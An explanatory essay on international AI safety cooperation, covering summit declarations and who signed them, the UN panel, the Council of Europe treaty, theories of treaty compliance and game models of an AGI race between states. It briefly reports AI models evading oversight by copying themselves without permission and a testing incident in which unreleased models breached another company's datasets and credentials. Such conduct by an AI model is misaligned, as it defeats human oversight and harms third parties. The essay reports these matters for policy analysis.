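# Uneven international cooperation on AI safety: defection, weak capacity and strategic rivalry between states

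## What states are asked to agree on, and which states matter

International cooperation on AI safety consists of governments trying to agree on, and then follow, common rules for building, testing and using AI systems that could do serious harm. It took its present form in November 2023, when 28 countries and the European Union issued a joint declaration at Bletchley Park in England. Three more summits, a United Nations forum, a UN scientific panel and one treaty have followed. The United States and China have each withheld support from some texts that the other accepted. Before 2026, most states had signed none of the summit texts.

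Most of the worry concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) defines frontier models as those that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day, so a system can drop out of the category without becoming less dangerous. Training and running such systems takes chips, data centres and electricity, together called compute. Because compute is bulky and expensive, governments can see, tax or withhold it more easily than an idea or a piece of code. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its trained parameters, the numbers that make it work. Anyone with enough compute can then run or alter the model, including by removing its safeguards, and the developer cannot take it back.

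A safety norm is a shared expectation, binding or voluntary, about how people build, test or use dangerous AI systems. The case for making such norms international is that the harm can cross borders. This is true of both severe risks that ministers named at the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024. A model might help a non-state group make chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight, for instance by copying itself without permission (*The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*, Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2024). A model trained under lax rules in one country can help a person in a second country attack a third. Careless testing can also hurt outsiders. In a discussion among policy specialists recorded in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), one participant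 pointed to a recent case in which OpenAI researchers testing unreleased models breached internal datasets and credentials at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A government that does too little about safety bears only part of the resulting damage, so it has less reason to prevent that damage than other governments would like.

### What the texts ask for

States are most often asked to agree on testing. The Bletchley text puts the main responsibility on developers, and the Seoul ministers added that governments should promote credible outside evaluations of models developed on their territory if those models could pose severe risks. They also planned to share test data and write testing guidelines through AI safety institutes, the public bodies that several governments had set up to study advanced models.

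The language on incidents is looser. The Seoul leaders said their cooperation "may include" monitoring "AI harms and safety incidents", and a UK government press release presented this as part of the work of a new network of institutes. No summit text obliges a government to tell others when something goes wrong.

Some requests concern particular uses of AI. The Council of Europe's AI convention requires each party to assess whether it needs a moratorium or ban on uses it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, but leaves the decision to that party. Tanner and colleagues report that UN Secretary-General António Guterres renewed a call for controls on autonomous weapons in July 2026.

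The most demanding request, to limit or pause the development of frontier AI, appears in none of the summit texts. The closest they come is the Seoul ministers' plan to identify thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be severe without mitigation. The ministers hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in Paris, but the Paris statement contains no thresholds. Companies went further than governments. According to *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, by the think tank IAPS, firms promised at Seoul not to develop or deploy a frontier model if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set themselves, though several had still not published the safety frameworks they were due to publish.

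Agreement understandably declines in this order. Testing takes staff time and money, whereas a state that limits development gives up capability, and a rival may not give up as much.

### Declarations, pledges, treaties and laws

These requests come in instruments of very different strength. A declaration states shared views and intentions but creates no legal duty. All the summit texts are declarations in this sense, whatever their titles. A voluntary pledge commits the pledger to a specific action, and the main penalty for failing is damage to its reputation. The Seoul company commitments are pledges. The US executive order of June 2026 set up another voluntary arrangement, under which developers give the federal government up to 30 days of access to certain models before release. Tanner and colleagues note that the order expressly disclaims any licensing requirement.

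A treaty creates legal duties, but normally only for the states that ratify it. Signing usually signals an intention to ratify, which can take years. A national law binds the companies and people within a jurisdiction, is enforced by regulators and courts, and needs no other country's consent. The European Union's AI Act has features of both, since one law covers 27 countries. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) describes it as the first legally binding international regulation of AI. Its rules on AI models became enforceable on 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026), although the EU had by then postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems by 16 months. Foreign firms that want European customers must also comply. Such a law may well do more for safety than a declaration with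 ninety signatures, but it does not bind a laboratory that sells nothing in Europe.

### Whose absence would matter

Counting signatures gives every state equal weight, which is misleading when AI computing power is so concentrated. The United States holds roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, according to figures from the UN scientific panel that Tanner and colleagues cite. A limit on frontier training that both accepted would cover about 90% of that capacity, while one without the United States would cover at most a quarter. A limit without China could still cover most of it, but the United States would probably no longer be willing to accept the limit, because China is the rival it most fears.

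The next group is the states that supply or house the hardware. Taiwan manufactures most of the world's advanced AI chips. The Dutch company ASML dominates the market for the machines that print them, South Korean firms make much of the specialised memory, and Japan supplies materials and equipment. The United Arab Emirates and other states host large data centres that foreign companies can rent. None of these places leads in frontier models, but if one ignored a shared limit, a country under restriction could buy or rent hardware there that it lacked at home. Taiwan is an awkward case because it has no seat at the UN and is not on any of the summit lists.

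Middle powers have technical or diplomatic influence but don't lead in frontier AI. They include the United Kingdom, France, Canada, India and Singapore, along with some hardware suppliers, such as Japan. They host the summits, run testing institutes and draft much of the language. India made the idea of middle powers a theme of its 2026 summit, according to *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026). If a middle power left an agreement, the remaining members would lose expertise and some legitimacy, but no leading frontier programme would escape the rules as a result.

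That leaves well over a hundred states whose absence from a training limit would do little to weaken it at present. They matter more for other purposes, because people can run an open-weight model in any of them, a reporting system has a gap wherever a government does not take part, and together they hold most of the votes in the UN General Assembly.

### Who has signed

The table counts only the countries on the official lists, not the EU or other organisations. The figures for the two latest summits come from lists published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) and India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026).

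| Text | Countries | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 | yes | yes |
| Seoul Declaration (leaders), May 2024 | 10 | yes | no |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | 27 | yes | no |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | 58 | no | yes |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | 90 | yes | yes |

Press counts differ from these, mostly because some countries signed late and some reporters included organisations. New Zealand joined the Bletchley text almost a year afterwards. TechCentral.ie's *More than 60 countries sign AI declaration at Paris summit* (2025) gave 61 countries three days after the Paris summit closed. The Indian government announced 88 countries and organisations for the New Delhi text on 21 February 2026 and 91 soon afterwards, as IANS reported in *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*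 (2026). The official list now has 92 entries, two of them organisations.

At least eighteen countries, including France, India, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea, appear on every list, using the wider ministerial text for Seoul. Neither the United States nor China does. Natorski observes that AI governance has many forums but only a few states that take part actively and continuously, and the lists support this. Türkiye signed at Bletchley and Seoul but not at the later summits. Russia and Iran first appear at New Delhi.

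The most notable refusal came in Paris, where the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign the statement. Nawar's opinion article *Global AI governance at a crossroads* reports their complaint that it lacked "operational clarity" and did too little about national security. Nawar argues that Washington saw the Paris text as an opening to supranational constraints and accepted the New Delhi text because it was purely voluntary. This is only partly convincing, since the Paris statement imposes no legal duties either, but one difference in wording supports it. The Paris text reaffirms a commitment to start a UN dialogue and a UN scientific panel on AI. The New Delhi text mentions neither, refers to "respecting national sovereignty", and repeatedly describes its initiatives as voluntary.

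The New Delhi text also gained its signatures by requiring less of states. IAPS points out that it omits frontier AI and the associated risks, and Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports that it does not address the concentration of computing power and know-how in a few countries and companies. Both leaders signed the first declaration and the latest one, but only the first covers the dangers of frontier systems.

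### The United Nations track

A General Assembly resolution of August 2025 created the UN's two AI bodies. One of them, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, has 40 members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. The United States requested a recorded vote on their appointment, which might otherwise have been a formality. The appointments passed by 117 votes to 2 in February 2026, according to Newsday, with Paraguay joining the United States in opposition and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. China, Russia and America's European and Asian allies voted in favour. The other 72 member states did not vote. An American diplomat, Lauren Lovelace, called the panel "a significant overreach of the U.N.'s mandate".

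The panel presented its first report in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the first AI forum to include all 193 UN members. The panel warned that it may be too late to act on a danger by the time the evidence for it is clear. It also found that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lagged behind. The co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, declined to recommend policies, saying this would politicise the evidence.

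The United States voted against the panel but attended the Dialogue, sending a White House adviser who spoke about adoption and economic growth. The EU's representative warned of a race to the bottom. In the roughly 1,500 written submissions made beforehand, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. For many states, the urgent problem is evidently that they have too little AI and too few people who understand it. Tanner and colleagues, who report these details, add that the Dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027. Meanwhile, the leading powers have been building their own groupings, China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the United States' supply-chain initiative, Pax Silica.

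### The one binding treaty

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, produced the only treaty devoted to AI that is meant to bind its parties. The Council of Europe (2024) opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. Twenty states and the EU have signed, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Canada, but not China or India. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, whose latest entry is from June 2026, lists only one ratification, by the EU in May 2026. The convention needs five ratifications to take effect, including three from Council of Europe members, according to the encyclopedia article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The EU is not a member, so on that record the convention still needed all three.

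Even in force, the treaty would leave out most of what rival powers compete over. It excludes national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests. It also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The treaty would therefore largely not apply to a company that trained a frontier model and kept it in-house.

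Under the Council of Europe's AI convention, each state may either apply the principles directly to private companies in general or take "other appropriate measures". Norway chose to apply the principles, and Ukraine chose other measures. *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024), a legal commentary published by Opinio Juris, argues that unclear scope is especially risky because the private sector develops and deploys so much AI. Monitoring relies on reports that the parties write about themselves.

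The signature lists show who agreed to what, but almost nothing about why. The United States refused to sign in Paris as a matter of stated policy. Nigeria signed at Bletchley, Seoul and Paris but is missing from the New Delhi list, which may be because it objected, its ministry was overstretched or it missed a deadline. It is just as hard to tell from the outside why China is absent from the Seoul texts. The right response to a state that stays out or falls short depends on whether it does not want to cooperate, is unable to, or does not think it should. A penalty does nothing for a government without trained inspectors, and technical aid will not persuade one that regards AI as a source of power over its rivals.

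## What counts as defection

A state defects when it chooses not to restrain itself as a shared rule requires, whether or not it has signed the rule. A country that never ratified a limit on frontier training could exceed the limit without breaking any law, but its rivals would be in about as much danger as if it had joined and cheated. Defection does not include cases where a government tried to comply but could not.

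Three questions sort most cases: whether the state had an obligation, whether its government chose the conduct, and whether it could have complied. The first determines whether the state broke its word, and the other two determine whether it defected. Choice and ability are separate questions because a capable government can still fall short by accident, for instance by misreading a vague clause in good faith.

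| Conduct | Obligation? | Chosen? | Able to comply? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing to sign | No | Yes | Usually | Defection only if the state then does what the rule asks states not to do |
| Signing and cheating in secret | Yes | Yes | Yes | Defection and breach |
| Breaching openly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Defection and breach |
| Withdrawing lawfully | Until the exit takes effect | Yes | Yes | Defection without breach, if the state then drops its restraint |
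| Free riding | Sometimes | Yes | Yes | Defection if a rule asks for the contribution; also a breach if the state had accepted the duty |
| Bargaining the terms down | Not yet | Yes | Yes | Neither, but the final rule may ask for nothing |
| Failing for want of means | Yes | No | No | A breach on its face, but not defection |

Cheating, open breach and withdrawal can all leave a state with the same forbidden weapon or model, but they give other states very different amounts of warning. An open breach is obvious at once, as when Germany invaded Belgium in 1914 despite a treaty guaranteeing Belgian neutrality. Withdrawal normally comes with notice. The arms agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union let either side leave if "extraordinary events" threatened its supreme interests. Chayes and Chayes point out in *On Compliance* (1993) that using such a clause does not violate the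 agreement, although it may weaken the regime.

The legal difference still has practical effects. Chayes and Chayes argue that a Soviet national missile defence would have provoked a limited military or political response if no treaty had restricted such systems. Building one in violation of the 1972 treaty, they argue, would have provoked broad hostility and put other cooperation at risk. Some survey evidence supports this mechanism. *Treaty Compliance and Violation* (Simmons 2010), a review of the political science research, describes experiments by Michael Tomz in which people were much more likely to oppose a policy after learning that it violated international law. Simmons cautions, however, that such opinions do not translate easily into electoral pressure.

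Bargaining down is the hardest item in the table to judge, because a state that weakens an agreement may then comply with it perfectly, and its compliance record would not reveal the problem. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) reports that governments reached consensus on an environmental plan for the Mediterranean by removing any meaningful restriction on dumping, and that pollution then increased.

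### Three hard cases

The American and British refusal to sign the Paris statement in February 2025 mostly doesn't count as defection, because neither government had a duty to sign and signing would have committed them to hardly any restraint. In the version published by the Prime Minister of Canada, the most specific items are an incubator for public-interest AI, a network of observatories on jobs and the two planned UN bodies. A country could reject the whole statement and still test its models very carefully.

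The two governments also had different reasons. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* traces the complaint about practical clarity and national security to a British spokesperson, while Washington reportedly disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and inclusivity. According to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, Britain "agreed with much" of the text and signed other agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the same summit. If its stated reason was sincere, Britain objected that the text did too little about security, which is close to the opposite of defecting.

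The American position gives more cause for concern. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that pro-growth policies should take priority over safety, and RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* quotes him as saying, "I am not here to talk about AI safety". These remarks are evidence about intentions, but whether the United States defected depends on how it then treated dangerous models, which cannot be inferred from its missing signature. A year later both governments signed the non-binding New Delhi declaration, as MeriTalk reported, and neither had to change its conduct to sign.

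A second kind of case is a government that endorses outside testing of frontier models, as ministers did at Seoul, but never funds it. The Seoul text is a declaration, so the obligation is political. Even treaties vary in how strongly they bind, and Simmons distinguishes the "must" of hard law from the "should" of soft law. Whether the government has defected depends on why the money is missing. Chayes and Chayes blame low domestic priority or a weak bureaucracy when states fail to file the reports that treaties require. Low priority is a choice, so it matters which explanation applies. A finance ministry that subsidises data centres but does not fund salaries for thirty evaluators has made such a choice. One way to check is to offer the money and the staff. A government that accepts them and builds the institute probably lacked means, while one that keeps declining probably lacks interest.

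A company may also break a rule that its government did not enforce. An AI treaty would formally bind states, but its aim would be to change how developers behave. Chayes and Chayes describe the same structure in treaties on air pollution, and suggest that a state may count as compliant once it has taken the formal legislative and administrative steps. Companies can break the rules even when their government is willing and able to enforce them. UN inspectors found that Iraq's nuclear weapons programme had drawn on suppliers in the United States and West Germany, whose governments were presumably among the most willing and able to control such exports.

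In fisheries, by contrast, Downs and colleagues report that compliance was poor under eleven international commissions, although the developed states that were often the main violators could have afforded to monitor catches. These states saw little reason to make their own fishermen obey rules that other countries would probably break. The governments were defecting, even though private boats caught the fish. A government can also use companies to do what it may not do itself. World trade rules barred the United States from imposing import quotas, so the Nixon administration's lawyers devised an arrangement under which Japanese steelmakers "voluntarily" limited their American sales.

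When an AI company breaks a promise its government made, the useful evidence of whether the government defected is whether it passed a law, whether anyone inspected the company, and what officials did once they knew of the breach. This test applies only if the state itself made the promise. The Indian government announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, but Fortune describes them as voluntary agreements that companies endorsed. A company that broke them would not put its home country in breach.

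### The managerial school

Outsiders can seldom observe directly whether a state chose not to comply or was unable to, so their judgement depends partly on what they expect to find. Scholars have disagreed about this since the early 1990s. The managerial school treats most failures as problems to solve together, while the enforcement school thinks serious cooperation requires a credible threat of punishment. The legal scholars Chayes and Chayes made the best-known managerial argument.

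1. Nobody can show statistically that states generally keep their agreements, or that they do so only when it suits them. Iraq invaded Iran and Kuwait but respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia, and there is no obvious way to score that. Both views are working assumptions.
2. For anyone trying to improve compliance, a general tendency to comply is the more useful assumption. It is also plausible. Following an existing rule saves officials the effort of recalculating, governments negotiate treaties to fit their interests, and they feel some duty to keep their promises.
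3. Deliberate breach is therefore uncommon. More often the terms are ambiguous, the state lacks capacity, or the required social and economic changes take time while circumstances shift.
4. Sanctions are costly, hard to organise and of doubtful effect. They also leave these causes in place.
5. Treaty bodies should therefore rely mainly on dialogue, clearer rules, openness and practical help, and should aim for an acceptable level of compliance rather than a perfect one.

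The last point rests on a comparison with speed limits. American police generally tolerate average motorway speeds about ten miles an hour above the limit, because they aim to contain speeding rather than abolish it.

Chayes and Chayes treat ambiguity, incapacity and delay as "defenses" in the legal sense. If the other parties accept the excuse and the state acted in good faith, then strictly speaking there was no violation. One of their examples shows how much depends on good faith. In the 1980s, the US Defense Department set up a legal unit to check space-based missile-defence tests against the 1972 treaty. The unit applied its rules conscientiously, but the rules were secret and often relied on design limits that outsiders could not observe. Chayes and Chayes doubt that Washington would have accepted similar Soviet tests. A government could easily do the same with AI, certifying that a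 training run stayed under a compute limit by using its own unpublished definition of where one run ends and the next begins.

The evidence for the third premise is thin. Chayes and Chayes cite Robert Keohane's survey of two hundred years of American foreign relations, which found only forty "theoretically interesting" cases where an inconvenient commitment raised serious doubt about whether to comply. But the survey covers one country and counts dilemmas rather than breaches. Chayes and Chayes also accept that tolerance for non-compliance should shrink as states rely more on each other's performance, and that security treaties should in principle demand strict compliance. They add that some slack is normal even in security treaties, since the United States kept the missile-defence treaty in force for years despite a Soviet radar that it considered a plain violation.

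### The enforcement school

Downs and colleagues accept that compliance is generally good and that states achieve it with little enforcement, but they deny that this makes enforcement unnecessary. Their argument depends on an agreement's depth, which in practice means how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it.

1. States choose which agreements to make, and they seldom put much effort into negotiating ones that they expect members to keep violating.
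2. Existing treaties are therefore mostly shallow. A high compliance rate may show only that the terms were easy.
3. Where each party gains from cooperation but would gain more by cheating while others comply, the temptation to cheat grows faster with depth than the benefits of the treaty do.
4. To deter cheating, the punishment must cost the cheat at least as much as it gained.
5. Deeper agreements therefore need stronger enforcement, and the record of shallow ones cannot show otherwise.

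They illustrate the selection problem with a school board member who wants to know whether budget cuts have harmed the local orchestras. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where rehearsals have fallen by 75%, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. She hears similarly few mistakes in both districts and concludes that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras that rehearse less may have switched from Mahler to Haydn, whose music is easier to play.

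A simple model illustrates the third and fourth premises. Two countries start with tariffs of 100%. A treaty that cuts these by 5% will hold if cheating brings two periods of retaliation. Deeper cuts need longer retaliation, and even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%. The exact figures depend on assumptions such as how much governments value the future, but there is a limit on depth even when both countries understand the treaty and are able to comply.

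The historical evidence is suggestive. SALT II, a US-Soviet arms agreement of 1979, allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70%. Most of the cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals credited to the Montreal Protocol came before states ratified it. World trade rules became more enforceable as they became deeper. Members authorised retaliation only once under the old system, but under the World Trade Organization approval became automatic unless every member objected. Downs and colleagues call the great powers' naval treaty after the First World War the most ambitious arms agreement ever made, and cheating on it was common. Japan's cruiser *Atago* exceeded its announced size by 20%. Vague terms may excuse some of the building on Pacific islands, but they hardly excuse an oversized warship, and Japan was clearly able to build a smaller one.

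Oil tanker pollution is a more ambiguous example, since both schools claim it. From 1954 to 1978, states tried to limit the oil that tankers discharged at sea, but discharges ran at three to thirty times the legal limit. States then required special ballast tanks instead, and compliance became almost perfect. Managerial scholars attribute this to the tanks being easy for inspectors to see. Downs and colleagues stress that ports could now turn away or detain a ship without the right certificate, costing its operator about $20,000 a day. Both were probably necessary, because ports could detain ships only for violations that inspectors could detect.

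The case for enforcement also has weaknesses. Measuring depth requires guessing what states would have done without the agreement, which gives the analyst a lot of freedom. Downs and colleagues concede that three large arms-reduction agreements from the end of the Cold War look deep and made no provision for enforcement, but they discount them because the Soviet system was collapsing. They may be right, but this removes the best counterexamples. Enforcement may also accompany depth partly because states that already want to cooperate deeply are more willing to accept it. Downs and colleagues think that changes in technology, prices and ideas have done more for cooperation than enforcement and dispute resolution combined, but governments don't know how to produce such changes on demand.

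### A test on European air pollution

The Gothenburg Protocol of 1999 allows an unusually clear test of the managerial explanations. It set European countries national ceilings for four air pollutants to meet by 2010, so anyone can calculate which countries complied and by what margin. In *Norms, Incentives, or Deadlines?*, Kokkvoll Tveit (2018) studied Norway's failure to comply, and in separate work tested all three explanations across the protocol's parties.

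Ambiguity did not explain the failures to comply, because the text is clear and the parties had not disagreed about what it required. To test whether weak capacity did, Kokkvoll Tveit measured both whether each country met its target and how far it was from the target, then compared these results with income per head and World Bank ratings of government effectiveness. More capable states did no better, and in some versions of the analysis they did worse. The parties had also had enough time to act, and unexpected developments explained only a small part of the failures.

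A later analysis by the same researcher covered 176 national targets under five European air-pollution protocols and accounted for the size of the cut each target required. An extra point on the World Bank scale, roughly the gap between Portugal and Finland, was associated with a result about 11 percentage points worse relative to the target. More demanding targets were also associated with worse results, as the enforcement school would expect.

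Norway's experience suggests how state capacity could hinder compliance. Its experts warned early that it would miss its target for nitrogen oxides, and a 1999 study put the cost of compliance at a modest 200 to 300 million kroner a year. Ministers repeatedly declined to act, while other parts of the same competent civil service helped the oil and gas industry expand, which raised emissions. Kokkvoll Tveit interprets this to mean that governments use their capacity for whichever goal they rank highest, so capacity helps compliance only when a government ranks compliance above any conflicting goal.

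The Norwegian case does not fit the enforcement school either. Norway introduced a tax on nitrogen oxides in 2007, too late to meet the deadline, and then cut emissions by more than it would have under business as usual, although no international body was threatening it. Emissions also fell in many other European countries after 2005, possibly because the approaching deadline made the problem seem more urgent.

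These results weaken the managerial explanations for countries with functioning ministries, but much less so for poorer countries, because most states in the data have middling or high capacity by world standards. The analyses also don't directly measure how much each government wanted to comply, which the proposed explanation depends on.

### What the two schools predict for AI

Both schools predict few clear violations of today's voluntary AI declarations. The managerial school would see the declarations as a first step. Its favourite precedent is the 1985 ozone convention, which set no substantive limits but led within two years to a protocol to halve the use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals. By 1990 states had agreed to phase them out. The school would therefore expect signatories to accept firmer duties gradually. It would also expect failures to occur mostly among governments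 that lack staff and money, and to become less common when those governments get help.

The enforcement school would expect signatories to behave much as they would have without signing. Other states also learn little about a government's intentions from its signature, because signing an AI declaration imposes almost no burden. Simmons explains that burdensome commitments can separate sincere governments from opportunistic ones, because an opportunist will not accept the burden of joining.

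So far the record fits the enforcement prediction better. Between Bletchley and New Delhi, the number of signatory countries more than tripled, while frontier risks dropped out of the text. Still, under three years is a short time. The ozone convention came eight years after the first UN conference on the ozone layer.

The two schools' predictions differ more for a binding limit on frontier training. The managerial school would expect most parties to try to comply. Disputes would mainly concern definitions, late reports and weak national regulators, and the other members could tolerate small lapses as long as nobody gained a decisive advantage. The enforcement school would expect states either to set the limit too high to constrain anyone or to be strongly tempted to exceed it. A limit that did constrain states would need a penalty at least as large as the gain from cheating, and that gain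 might be enormous if cheating secured a lasting lead in AI.

Downs and colleagues suggest getting around this by admitting only states that will seldom need to defect and letting them set stricter rules among themselves. That could work for testing standards or incident reports. It works badly for a training limit, because the United States and China have the strongest reasons to defect and also hold most of the relevant computing power. Lack of capacity would probably explain a small state's failure to file its incident reports, but it probably wouldn't explain why either of these two broke a training limit, since neither is short of engineers or officials.

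## Why a state might prefer to race

The United States and China both have the capacity to comply with a limit on frontier training. If either broke such a limit, the most likely reason would be that its leaders expected to gain by racing. A racing government's top priority for AI is to reach a goal before its rivals do. It avoids rules that would slow its own developers and tries to slow its rivals. The goal is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every kind of mental work.

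Racing has prominent supporters. A commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended in 2024 a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have both said that a more democratic world depends on democracies getting there before authoritarian states. The common argument runs roughly as follows:

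1. Whoever gains the lead in AI will gain a decisive advantage over everyone else.
2. A state that holds back alone will lose that advantage to a rival and may never recover.
3. A rival could promise to hold back and secretly carry on.
4. No authority above states could make it keep the promise.
5. Every state therefore does best to race, whatever the others do.

The first premise is the most disputed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that very advanced AI might let its owner dominate a country that had only today's systems, but they doubt that a small lead would be enough. If AI capability came in numbered levels, a state at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. Long leads are also hard to keep, because catching up tends to be easier than advancing the frontier, and a rival can train its own model on the leader's outputs or steal the leader's model. Experts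 generally place AI companies at level two or three on a common five-level scale of security, where level five can withstand the best-resourced states. The main counterargument is that AI may speed up AI research so much that a lead of months becomes an enormous gap before anyone can copy the leader's advances. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes the work of AI coding agents as arguably an early stage of this process. A decisive lead is therefore a real possibility, though the first state to reach AGI would not automatically have one.

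Whether holding back alone is disastrous depends on how much a state can lose before it has to react. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) compares Britain and Austria after the Napoleonic Wars. Britain, as an island, could wait until an aggressor had revealed itself, but Austria had strong neighbours on all sides and could not. American officials disagreed about their own country's margin of safety when they considered a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the country would be safe even if the Soviet Union gained a lead. Supporters replied, "If we let the Russians get the super first, catastrophe becomes all but certain." The United States can presumably wait longer than China because it has a large lead in computing power. That advantage matters little if even a short lead is decisive, so the second premise largely depends on the first.

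States could cheat secretly, but frontier training still needs large computing sites that are relatively easy to monitor. That could change if training becomes more efficient or is spread over many sites. The fourth premise is true of every treaty, and states can still punish one another without a world government, as they do over tariffs.

Even if the first four premises all hold, the conclusion follows only if a state would rather race while its rival holds back than have both hold back. Planners can easily overlook that comparison. In 1903 a British army memorandum on whether to build a railway towards Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, compared the outcomes if Britain built one, if Russia did and if both did. It favoured building, but Jervis notes that it never mentioned the possibility that neither would build.

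### Two games

The numbers in the table show why this comparison matters. They are the payoffs to one state, and its rival faces the same choices.

| | Rival restrains itself | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State restrains itself | 4 | 0 |
| State races (prisoner's dilemma) | 5 | 2 |
| State races (assurance game) | 3 | 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a state does better by racing whatever its rival does. If the rival holds back, racing gives the state a payoff of 5 instead of 4, and if the rival races, 2 instead of 0. Both states therefore race and get 2 each, although both would have got 4 by holding back. Promising to hold back doesn't help, because each state would gain by breaking the promise.

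In the assurance game, racing against a restrained rival pays only 3, because an unsafe race endangers the winner too. Joint restraint is now the best outcome for both states, but each still needs some confidence in the other. Jervis calls this game the Stag Hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if nobody leaves to chase a rabbit. Let *p* be the chance that the rival holds back. The expected payoffs are:

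- Restraint: 4*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 4*p*
- Racing: 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*

Restraint is at least as good as racing when 4*p* ≥ 2 + *p*, that is, when *p* is at least two thirds. At 80% confidence, restraint is worth 3.2 and racing 2.8. At 50%, restraint is worth 2 and racing 2.5, so even a government that prefers joint restraint will race.

The prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game when the risk of disaster makes racing alone worth less than joint restraint. Suppose that racing alone is worth 5 if it goes well and 0 if it ends in disaster, which makes disaster as bad as being left behind. A 40% chance of disaster lowers the expected value of racing alone to 3, and any chance above 20% lowers it below the 4 from joint restraint. If the government instead rates disaster at −20, any chance above 4% is enough. Two governments could therefore agree on the odds and still disagree about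 racing, because one fears defeat about as much as catastrophe. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials who find losing unacceptable might tolerate "a double-digit risk of losing control". If such officials rate disaster at 0, the same as defeat, racing alone at a 10% risk would be worth 4.5 to them, still more than joint restraint.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make their case with a similar series of tables, using numbers only to rank the outcomes. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma in which the payoff is 3 for joint restraint, 4 for racing alone, 2 for mutual racing and 0 for lone restraint. The dangers of a race lower the payoff for mutual racing to 1, but racing is no less tempting because racing alone still beats joint restraint. Doubts about whether a lead would be decisive then lower the payoff for racing alone to 3,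 the same as for joint restraint. Finally, the benefits of cooperation raise the payoff for joint restraint to 5, and the game becomes a stag hunt. A state that thinks a lead would probably be decisive, or that cooperation would achieve little, can therefore accept everything they say about the dangers of a two-sided race and still be in a prisoner's dilemma.

They also leave open whether human extinction would be so much worse than a rival's victory that mutual racing becomes the worst outcome. If so, the states would be playing the game Jervis calls Chicken, in which a state that is sure its rival will race should back down. But the greater danger could also reward stubbornness, because each government would gain by convincing the other that it will never back down.

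*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) argues that AI development has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma among many players, provided that each player does better by racing whatever the others do, and that all of them would be better off if everyone held back than if everyone raced. If the total harm from one racer is fixed and everyone shares it, each racer bears a smaller part of the harm it causes as the number of players grows, so restraint becomes harder. But the two sides dispute whether a player does better by racing.

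### When the game repeats

Because states deal with each other repeatedly, restraint can last even in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each state holds back until the other races, and then races forever. A state that breaks the agreement gains 1 in that round, getting 5 instead of 4, but loses 2 in every later round, getting 2 instead of 4. If each round carries a fraction *w* of the weight of the one before, the later losses add up to 2*w* + 2*w*² + …, or 2*w*/(1 − *w*). They equal or exceed the gain when *w* is at least one third. If *w* is one half, for example, the state gains 1 and loses 2.

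The threat of punishment works only if the other state notices the breach and can still respond. Dasdan points out that observation need not be perfect as long as players are patient and punishment is strong enough. Jervis recommends splitting a large bargain into several small ones, so that neither side can gain much from a single betrayal. For AI, this might favour a short, renewable limit on training over a decades-long promise.

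If a state could gain a decisive lead by racing once, and then collect 5 in every later round, no threat would deter it, and the more its leaders cared about the future, the more they would want to race. The agreement can fail even if racing might not secure the lead. Suppose a breach has a one in three chance of securing a permanent lead and otherwise brings the usual punishment. The agreement then holds only if the weight on the future is at least one half. At a chance of two in three, the expected payoff after a breach is 4 a round, the same as from continued restraint, so the threat no longer deters a breach.

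One response is to punish earlier. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose that states deter one another by threatening to disable any project that comes close to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. States would use covert sabotage or cyberattacks, with missile strikes on data centres as a last resort. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this might buy time but do not endorse it. If developers learned to block sabotage and hacking, only missile strikes would be left. The threat would also do little to stop improvements in algorithms, which don't depend on any particular site.

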